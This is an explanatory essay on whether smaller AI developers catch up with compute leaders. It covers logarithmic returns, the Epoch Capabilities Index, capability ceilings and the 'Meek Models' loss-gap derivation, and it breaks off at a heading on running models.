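# Saturating returns and capability ceilings: when AI followers catch up with compute leaders

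## What is a compute lead, and how is a capability gap measured?

AI developers build their models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. This computing power is called *compute*, and over the past decade more of it has usually produced a better model. The developer with the most compute is the leader, and any developer with less is a follower. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and it can be large. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that the American company Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than its Chinese rivals MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

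The same money buys a better model every year because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Leaders and followers both benefit, at least in part, but researchers disagree about how this affects the leader's advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, concluded that large investors can stay ahead even while their earlier capabilities spread to everyone else. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, started from similar premises and concluded that developers with tiny budgets will end up close to the best models. Epoch AI points out that if both sides benefit equally from an efficiency gain, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Whether it keeps producing the same gap in capability depends heavily on how capability is measured.

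### Compute and efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Inference compute is what a finished model uses each time it answers. A developer can use it to serve more users or to let the model reason longer about one problem, so a gap can open between two developers even if their models had equal training compute. A given amount of inference compute also supports more work over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

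Pilz and colleagues split the path from money to performance into two steps. Hardware price-performance, the number of operations that a dollar buys, turns an investment *i* into an amount of compute, f_h(*i*). Algorithmic efficiency then turns that compute into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(*i*))

Both functions improve over time. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, by Epoch AI's figures. Calling the other function "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because it also includes better training data. Better data may account for most of the gain, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

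Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which makes training runs from different years comparable. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, then 10²⁴ operations today count as 3 × 10²⁴ operations last year.

The multiplier's growth rate is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues use 2.8 times a year, a figure from research on the initial phase of training in models up to 2023. Epoch AI's best guess, which also counts later training phases, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023–2025 by tracking the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. All these estimates rest on limited data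 because few developers publish their training compute.

Applying a single algorithmic multiplier to every developer is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In the results that Epoch AI quotes, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. The saving grew with the size of the run, which favours developers who can afford large runs. However, the paper's experiments are tiny by present standards, and it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to reach its conclusions about large models. Some gains also stay within the company that found them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold improvement to shared algorithmic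 progress, but finds that some developers' models need up to 61 times as much compute as others' to reach the same capability. A leader's advantage in effective compute can therefore be larger than its advantage in chips, or smaller if the follower has better methods.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Rising efficiency lowers the price of any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In their example, training a program to label photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two trends they report account for most of this drop. Chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, a factor of 4 over the period, and the compute needed for this accuracy halved every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together, these trends would lower the cost by a factor of about 160, compared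 with the observed factor of about 200.

Language models show the same pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from many tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126. V3.2, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2025, scored 146 with about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

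Rising efficiency also improves the performance developers can get from a given amount of compute, which is the performance effect. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small 2025 model, gpt-oss-20b, took as much compute to train as the company's GPT-3 did in 2020 and does substantially better on a broad test of exam questions.

On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect moves the curve to the left and the performance effect moves it up. Both describe the same shift, but they give quite different impressions of the race. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a "Capability X" that appears above a certain level of performance. As efficiency rises, the investor reaches that level first, the company later and the individual last. Anyone watching only Capability X sees the followers catching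 up. But by the time the individual has it, the investor's model is well past that level and may have capabilities that nobody else can reach. Pilz and colleagues say this picture holds only if performance has no ceiling.

### Loss, accuracy and time horizon

Prediction loss describes how badly a language model guesses the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. At a probability of one quarter the loss is 1.39. Researchers average this over a long text, and lower is better. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula fitted to earlier training runs, in which C is compute:

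L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The first term shrinks as compute grows. The 1.7 is the irreducible loss, which more compute can't remove because human text is never fully predictable. Even a perfect model would be about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Loss follows compute very regularly, which makes it convenient for theory, but it is far from a measure of anything users want, and the paper acknowledges that it may not correspond to general capability.

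Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, so it cannot exceed 100%. The accuracy gap between two models depends a good deal on the test. In figures compiled by Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 scores 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and a much smaller model trained on its outputs scores 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they score 71.5% and 49.1%, a gap of 22.4 points.

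The time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on tasks that mostly involve software, runs the model several times on each task, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model usually works several times faster than the human, so the horizon indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another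 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Task length, as a measure of capability, has no maximum. Leading models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). However, equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

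### Compute ratio, score gap and time lag

The distance between two developers can mean a compute ratio, a score gap (the difference between their results at one date) or a time lag (how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level). These measures are not interchangeable, though people often treat them as if they were.

Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute and both keep their budgets constant. Both also get the yearly gains that Gundlach and colleagues assume, 1.4 times from hardware and 2.8 times from algorithms, or about 3.9 times combined. At that rate, effective compute grows tenfold in 20 months, so the follower is always 20 months behind. The loss formula from Gundlach and colleagues then gives the following results:

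| | At the start | After 3.4 years | After 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's effective compute | 10²⁰ | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Leader's effective compute | 10²¹ | 10²³ | 10²⁵ |
| Compute ratio | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Time lag | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| Gap in loss | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The compute ratio and the time lag stay constant, but the gap in loss falls by three quarters. With a constant lag, the gap in time horizon grows instead. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a follower seven months behind on this measure can handle tasks about a quarter as long as the leader's. When the leader can handle 40-hour tasks, the follower can handle tasks of about 10 hours, a gap of about 30 hours. After one more doubling, the gap is about 60 hours.

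A lag in time can also shrink while the score gap stays the same, if the leader starts improving faster. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. For models without that ability, it rose by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. An 8-point gap equals 16 months of progress at the slower pace and about 7 months at the faster one.

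Even converting a score gap into a time lag is imprecise. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and by four months on average. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The same score gap can correspond to such different lags because leading models improve in jumps. A new model may score several points above the follower's level on the day it is released, which widens the score gap without lengthening the lag.

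### Constant budgets and growing rivals

The example above held both budgets constant, but leaders keep increasing theirs. Epoch AI estimates that training costs at the frontier are growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year. The effect of this growth depends on who the follower is.

The follower in Gundlach and colleagues' model is a developer that always spends $1,000 on training, such as an individual or a small academic group. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, so after five years it is spending nearly 600 times as much. Efficiency gains alone still increase the follower's effective compute 3.9 times a year, but the leader's grows about 14 times. The follower takes almost two years to reach the level of effective compute that the leader reached in one, and almost ten to reach the level that the leader reached in five. Both the compute ratio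 and the time lag keep growing indefinitely. Gundlach and colleagues predict convergence only in the sense that the gap in loss closes, which is a much narrower claim than "followers catch up" might suggest.

The budget of a rival laboratory such as DeepSeek or Zhipu AI grows too. If it grows as fast as the leader's, the compute ratio stays fixed, and at these growth rates a tenfold ratio amounts to a lag of ten or eleven months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In its essay on the subject, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between the two countries' developers has not changed much over time.

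The growth of the leader's spending is the less certain part of both cases. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that it can last only while revenue rises quickly enough to pay for it. If the leader's spending levelled off, its compute ratio to even a follower on a constant budget would stop growing, though the ratio might already be enormous.

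## Why does a fixed compute ratio keep a constant gap under logarithmic returns?

Under logarithmic returns, multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score. A leader with ten times the follower's effective compute is then 10 points ahead, say at 110 to the follower's 100. If better chips and methods multiply everyone's effective compute by ten, the scores rise to 120 and 110, and the gap is still 10 points.

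### The derivation

Let C be the compute that a developer's budget would buy at the prices of some starting year, and let E be the factor by which cheaper chips and better algorithms have multiplied its value since then. Logarithmic returns mean that capability P is

P = a + b ln(E × C)

Here a sets the zero of the scale, and b sets how much capability a given multiplication of compute adds. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

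P = a + b ln E + b ln C

The first two terms are the same for both developers. Subtracting the follower's capability from the leader's removes them:

gap = b ln C_leader − b ln C_follower = b ln R

The gap depends on the compute ratio R but not on E. In the example, b is about 4.34, so a ratio of 10 gives a gap of 10 points whether E is 1 or 1,000. A ratio of 2 gives a gap of 3 points, and a ratio of 100 gives 20.

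With a fixed compute ratio, a logarithmic curve keeps the larger investor's lead constant. This result is more specific than that of Pilz and colleagues, who make no claim about the curve's slope, so in their model the lead could shrink or grow.

The percentage gap between two models' scores isn't meaningful, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If the follower's score rises from 100 to 110 while the leader's rises from 110 to 120, the lead falls from 10% to about 9%, but the models aren't converging. Adding 1,000 to every score would change both percentages without changing either model.

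E drops out only if both developers have the same efficiency. Otherwise the gap is

gap = b ln R + b ln(E_leader / E_follower)

A follower with a tenth of the compute but twice the efficiency is 7 points behind instead of 10. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and the follower gets each new method six months late, the delay adds about 2 points to the gap, but the gap still stays constant. This holds only if b also stays constant. New methods that help large training runs more than small ones, as the transformer seems to have done, raise b and so widen the gap even when the compute ratio stays the same.

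### From a score gap to a time lag

The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of R. If it grows by a factor of g each year, this takes t years, where gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln R / ln g

For a tenfold ratio, ln R is 2.30. If the follower's budget is constant, g is 3.9 and the lag is 1.7 years, the 20 months of the earlier example. If its spending also grows 3.6-fold a year, g is 14 and the lag is a little over 10 months.

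Neither a nor b appears in this formula, so the lag is the same for any measure that keeps rising with effective compute. The score gap doesn't depend on g. If both developers stopped increasing their budgets, the follower would still be 10 points behind, but it would take 20 months instead of 10 to reach the leader's current score. A longer lag can therefore result from a slowdown across the whole field, even when the score gap hasn't changed.

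### When the ratio itself grows

Suppose the leader's spending grows by a factor of s_leader each year and the follower's by s_follower. The compute ratio after t years is its starting value R₀ multiplied by (s_leader / s_follower)ᵗ, and the gap becomes

gap = b ln R₀ + b t ln(s_leader / s_follower)

The second term rises linearly, so a compute ratio that grows exponentially widens the gap by a fixed amount each year. In the table, the compute ratio starts at tenfold and the leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year. The lag is the time the follower needs to reach the level the leader has at that date.

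| Yearly growth in follower's spending | Compute ratio after 3 years | Score gap: start → 3 years | Time lag: start → 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 467 | 10 → 27 points | 20 → 54 months |
| 2-fold | 58 | 10 → 18 points | 13 → 24 months |
| 3.6-fold | 10 | 10 → 10 points | 10 → 10 months |

Under these assumptions, the gap between the leader and a follower on a constant budget widens by 5.6 points a year. If the follower doubles its training budget every year, the gap still widens by 2.6 points a year.

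### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

To test whether capability follows the logarithm of compute, we need a scale that covers many years of models. A single benchmark is poorly suited to this because it only distinguishes models within a limited range of ability. For example, GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better.

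Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI to get around this. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method assigns one number to each model, its capability, and two to each benchmark, its difficulty and its slope. The predicted score is

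score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. Equal steps in capability therefore add less and less accuracy as scores approach 100%.

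A computer searches for the numbers whose predictions come closest to the real scores. An old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale even if they have no test in common, because models from the years between have taken some of the old model's tests and some of the new one's. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and the paper sets both using WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Epoch AI's public index uses the same method with different units.

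A single number leaves out real differences between models, so a model that leads by a few points overall may trail in some fields. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places from images. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, now at the top of the index, leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

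### How closely capability follows compute

Neither training compute nor release dates enter the calculation of the capability numbers. Ho and colleagues bring compute in afterwards, with the formula

capability = k ln(training compute) + algorithmic quality

The slope k corresponds to b in the derivation. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted through all models would attribute some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. The paper therefore estimates k within families of models that share a training recipe. Three families had enough data, each a generation of Meta's Llama with four models. Their slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. A line through all models with known compute had a slope of 0.22, which was higher, as expected.

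At the average slope, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, somewhat more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Those two models are 24 points apart on the public ECI scale, so a tenfold compute ratio should produce a gap of roughly 9 points. Epoch AI measured an 8-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026, which is close to that estimate but doesn't establish that compute caused the gap.

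In the paper's data, capability appears to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. But twelve models from one company are limited evidence for this, and Ho and colleagues warn that the relation may not be linear. They also lacked the data to check whether better algorithms change k, which would make efficiency gains larger at some scales than at others. Because k is uncertain, so is the size of any lead. Across the three Llama families, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of between 0.28 and 0.46 units.

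Compute predicts scores less reliably across developers. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that of GPT-5, released a month later, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. Grok 4 had more than seven times the compute but scored 147 to GPT-5's 150. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, but Grok 4 does not show the lead of about 8 points that the Llama slope would predict from compute alone. Differences in efficiency, or in how well a company uses its compute, can offset a large compute ratio.

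### How far the method builds the result in

The straight line comes partly from using a sigmoid. Ho and colleagues chose the sigmoid partly because benchmark scores tend to trace an S-shape as compute grows. If a score is a sigmoid function of the logarithm of compute, undoing the sigmoid gives a capability number that rises linearly with that logarithm. The data could still have departed from a straight line, because one set of capability numbers has to fit dozens of benchmarks at once.

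The constant gap is partly a convention, because benchmark scores alone cannot show which capability scale is right, and more data would not change this. If we replace each of the paper's capability and difficulty numbers x with eˣ and adjust the formula to match, the new numbers predict every benchmark score exactly as well as the old ones and rank the models in the same order. But on the new scale, capability rises as a power of compute, so a fixed compute ratio produces a gap that widens as models improve.

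The claim holds on either scale if it is stated in terms of the odds of a correct answer, meaning the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Under the fitted model, a fixed compute ratio multiplies these odds by a fixed factor on any one benchmark. For a tenfold ratio, a slope of 1 and the average k, the factor is about 1.5. When the follower scores 50%, the leader scores about 60%, and when the follower scores 90%, the leader scores about 93%. The ratio of their odds is the same in both cases, but the accuracy gap falls from about 10 percentage points to about 3.

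METR's time horizons are measured in human working time, so they provide a check from outside the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability scale, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. With the average k, this implies that ten times the compute makes the horizon about four times as long. A constant gap on the capability scale therefore corresponds to a constant ratio between the two developers' time horizons.

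### Google DeepMind's internal index

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm grows by the same amount every year, so under logarithmic returns, capability should rise steadily too. Google DeepMind reported something like this in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI had begun to automate some parts of the work. According to the news outlet Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

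The explanation is plausible. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing Gemini 4 as "our most ambitious pre-training run yet" months before its release. Still, this is fairly weak evidence for a logarithm in particular. A straight line over time could also come from returns that diminish faster than a logarithm, offset by inputs that grow faster and faster. One model above the trend suggests that more compute still adds capability, but it isn't enough to determine the shape of the curve. The company's explanation also combines compute with organisational changes, and outsiders can't judge their separate effects.

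Other evidence points to acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautiously attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Google DeepMind's account has shifted too. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

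Faster progress can be consistent with logarithmic returns, because effective compute may be growing faster. But it casts doubt on the assumption that both developers have the same E, since a leader whose models speed up its own research gets the resulting methods first and may keep them secret. If shared algorithmic gains remain 2.8-fold a year and the leader makes a further 2.8-fold gain each year that it keeps to itself, the gap widens by about 4.5 points a year with no change in the compute ratio, on the scale where a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points. If the follower instead gets the same methods after a fixed delay, the gap widens at first and then settles at a higher level.

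### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that logarithmic returns are already very poor. Graphs of AI performance against compute usually have a logarithmic compute axis, so a straight line, which developers often present as a success, means that equal gains in performance require exponentially more compute. Ord notes that computer scientists normally take such a relation as a sign that a problem is intractable or an approach is brute force. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling results, halving the prediction loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. Ord calls the contrast between this inefficiency and AI's impressive progress the scaling paradox.

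According to him, better algorithms don't remove the problem. They cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a constant factor each year, but the next step up still requires the same multiple of compute as before. In the formula, they raise E and don't change b.

The objection concerns how much compute a leader needs to extend its lead. Going from 10 points ahead to 20 means raising the compute ratio from 10 to 100, so if the follower's compute stays fixed, the leader needs ten times its present compute. A follower that is 10 points behind also needs ten times its present compute to catch up, if the leader's stays fixed. Poor returns therefore make a lead hard to close as well as hard to extend.

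Ord himself notes that compute budgets started low enough for companies to multiply them thousands of times, and that financial returns may grow much faster than a technical score. Whether those returns keep pace with spending depends on how much value each point adds. Suppose every 10 points cost ten times the compute and multiply a model's economic value by v. If v is 4, ten times the spending buys only four times the value, so the return on each dollar falls. If v is 10, value keeps pace with spending. If v is 20, the largest developer gets the best return on each dollar, and every developer has a reason to spend as much as it can raise.

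On the estimates above, task length grows about fourfold for each tenfold increase in compute. If value were proportional to the length of task a model can complete, v would be 4, but it may well not be proportional. A model that can finish a week-long project can replace work that a model limited to hour-long tasks could not, however many of them it completed, and a model that improves its developer's own research is worth even more. But a customer whose tasks all take an hour gains little from a model that can work for a week.

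## How does a ceiling let followers catch up?

Under logarithmic returns, capability can rise without limit, and a fixed compute ratio is always worth the same number of points. On a measure with a maximum, the points run out. Suppose a test score follows the sigmoid curve σ(x), and x rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in effective compute. A leader with ten times the follower's compute is then always one unit ahead. When the leader's x is 0 it scores 50%, and the follower, at −1, scores 27%. Better chips and algorithms then multiply both developers' effective compute by the same factor:

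| Shared efficiency gain | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23 points |
| 1,000-fold | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7 points |
| 100,000-fold | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1 point |

The compute ratio is 10 in every row. At the 3.9-fold yearly efficiency growth that Gundlach and colleagues assume, the thousandfold gain takes about five years and the hundred-thousandfold gain about eight and a half. The follower still reaches each score 20 months after the leader, but the gap between their scores at any given time keeps shrinking. By the last row, the leader has less than one point left to gain.

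The gap was also small at the beginning, when the leader scored 5% and the follower scored 2%. It then widened to a maximum of 24 points, with the leader at 62% and the follower at 38%, before it began to close. The same two developers can therefore seem to diverge on a hard new test while converging on an old one.

Projections for real tasks also show gains that shrink as scores rise. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked at how often AI-written programs work. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. A budget of $1 billion would apparently lift it only to about 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. Record pass rates were already higher than that, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

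### Technical and practical ceilings

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two reasons a leader might stop gaining. At a technical ceiling, the model has extracted all the information relevant to the task from its training data, so its accuracy can't rise. At a practical ceiling, accuracy still rises, but the improvement is no longer useful.

The idea of a technical ceiling comes from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), which divides learning into three phases. With very few examples, a model does no better than guessing. With more, its error falls steadily as a power of the amount of data. Eventually the error should reach a floor, partly because what the model predicts is uncertain and partly because of faults such as mislabelled examples. The paper found this floor only in toy problems. None of its real applications, which included translation and speech recognition,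 had reached it.

A technical ceiling also depends on the training method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how low the loss can go with fixed data and unlimited compute. Combining many copies of a model that differ only in their random starting points and the order of their training data brings the loss towards a lower floor than making a single model ever larger. A leader that seems to have reached a ceiling may therefore only have exhausted its current method, and a better method would reopen the gap until followers learned to use it.

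Practical ceilings are easier to find. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled application that recognises a fixed set of commands and doesn't benefit from better accuracy on rare words. A fairly weak language model may already catch most harmful phrases in a content filter, and programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. This kind of ceiling depends on the application rather than the model, so a speech model that is as good as anyone needs for switching on lights may still be poor at transcribing a noisy meeting.

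### Why the ceiling stops only the leader

Near the ceiling, the curve of performance against investment is flat. When efficiency gains shift the curve to the left, a leader near the ceiling gains almost nothing, so the performance effect nearly disappears. A follower is still on the slope, so its performance improves. The access effect continues because the cost of reaching any level below the ceiling keeps falling.

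In the example above, scoring 99% takes about 40,000 times as much compute as scoring 50%. Each tenfold efficiency gain cuts the cost of scoring 99% by a factor of ten, which lets smaller developers afford it. The leader, at 99.3%, can gain at most another 0.7 points, no matter how efficient its chips and algorithms become.

Pilz and colleagues add that rapidly diminishing returns could also help followers catch up, even without an obvious ceiling. Returns would have to diminish faster than logarithmically, since logarithmic returns keep the gap constant. Fogelson and colleagues later worked out how quickly returns must diminish for the gap to close, and proved that it closes on any measure with an upper bound.

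### The Meek Models argument

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues apply this reasoning to prediction loss, where the ceiling on capability corresponds to a minimum loss, the irreducible 1.7. The "meek" model is trained on a constant budget of $1,000, which initially buys about 10²⁰ operations. The 3.6-fold yearly growth in the leader's spending comes from dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute from 2010 to 2022 by the 1.4-fold yearly growth from better hardware.

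Write g_h for yearly hardware gains (1.4), g_a for algorithmic gains (2.8) and g_i for the growth of the leader's spending (3.6). C₀ is the starting compute, and A and α are the constants in the loss formula, 1070 and 0.155. After t years the gap in loss is

gap = A[(g_h g_a)ᵗ C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_h g_a g_i)ᵗ C₀]^(−α)

The irreducible loss is the same for both developers and cancels out. What remains is the difference between their reducible losses, the part that more compute can still remove. Both start at 0.85. The follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year, which cuts its reducible loss by 19% a year. The leader's grows 14-fold, which cuts its reducible loss by 34%. The formula therefore simplifies to

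gap ≈ 0.85 × (0.81ᵗ − 0.66ᵗ)

| Years | Leader's spending ÷ follower's | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

At first both developers have plenty of loss left to remove and the leader removes it faster, so the gap opens. But the leader's 34% annual cut removes less loss each year. By year five the leader has only 0.110 left, and cutting that by a third removes less than the follower removes by cutting 0.295 by a fifth. From then on the follower improves faster in absolute terms, although the leader is spending hundreds of times as much. If the compute ratio is constant instead, the gap shrinks from the start.

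The leader can't keep this up indefinitely, because in year 20 it would have to spend more than $100 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if investment stops growing after five years and found little difference. By their formula, the gap in loss in year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09, although the leader would be spending 580 times as much as the follower instead of 340,000 times. Near the floor, even an enormous change in the compute ratio hardly affects the loss.

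### When the gap peaks

The gap is largest when both losses are falling at the same absolute speed. The follower's reducible loss falls at a rate of α ln(g_h g_a) times its current size, and the leader's at α ln(g_h g_a g_i) times its current size. The two speeds are therefore equal when the follower's reducible loss is larger than the leader's by the ratio of these rates:

ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a) = 2.64 / 1.37 = 1.93

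The ratio of the two losses starts at 1 and grows by a factor of g_i^α each year. Setting g_i^(αt) equal to 1.93 and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(1.93) / (α ln g_i) = 0.658 / (0.155 × 1.27) ≈ 3.3 years

Gundlach and colleagues call this the inflection point, though it is the gap's maximum. Its timing doesn't depend on A or the starting budget. It depends heavily on α, because α and t affect the gap's growth and decline only through their product. Halving α doubles both the time to the peak and the time the gap then takes to close.

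Estimates of the exponent differ by a factor of three. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace the main ones. The 0.155 comes from the original fit to Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how loss depends on model size and data. A reanalysis of the same data by Epoch AI gives 0.178. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study gave 0.057. A third group of estimates lies in between: *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured 0.093 in its own experiments and cites another study's range of 0.092 to 0.106. Putting these values into the formula gives the following times:

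| Exponent | Source | Gap peaks after | Gap falls to half its peak after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.178 | Epoch AI's reanalysis of Chinchilla | 2.9 years | 8 years |
| 0.155 | Original Chinchilla fit | 3.3 years | 9 years |
| 0.093 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 5.6 years | 15 years |
| 0.057 | OpenAI's 2020 study | 9.1 years | 25 years |

The last row is the least reliable. Pearce and Song found that OpenAI's study used small models, left some of their parameters out of the count, and fitted a formula with no irreducible loss. When they simulated the Chinchilla law under the same conditions, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, close to OpenAI's. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies whose formula has no irreducible loss find an exponent of about 0.05. Such a formula treats a curve that flattens towards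 1.7 as if it were heading for zero, so the fitted slope is gentler.

The 0.093 estimate is harder to dismiss, because the researchers behind it did subtract an irreducible loss. They point out that Chinchilla used different text and split it into tokens differently, both of which can affect the exponent. Their experiments were small, however. In *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school, Murray says that the gap peaks after roughly five years, which fits an exponent of about 0.1 better than the paper's own 0.155.

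When the gap is widest depends on when the follower's budget was last enough to train one of the best models. Gundlach and colleagues put that date at 2017 for a budget of $1,000, which places the widest gap in about 2020. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, they expect it in the early to mid-2020s. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, suggests that the biggest advantages of huge training budgets may already have arrived. But followers with larger budgets would reach the widest gap later. On the same assumptions, a developer that stayed at GPT-4's 2023 budget, reportedly up to $100 million, would reach it in about 2026 with the Chinchilla exponent, or 2028 to 2029 with an exponent of 0.093.

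### Running a model instead of training one

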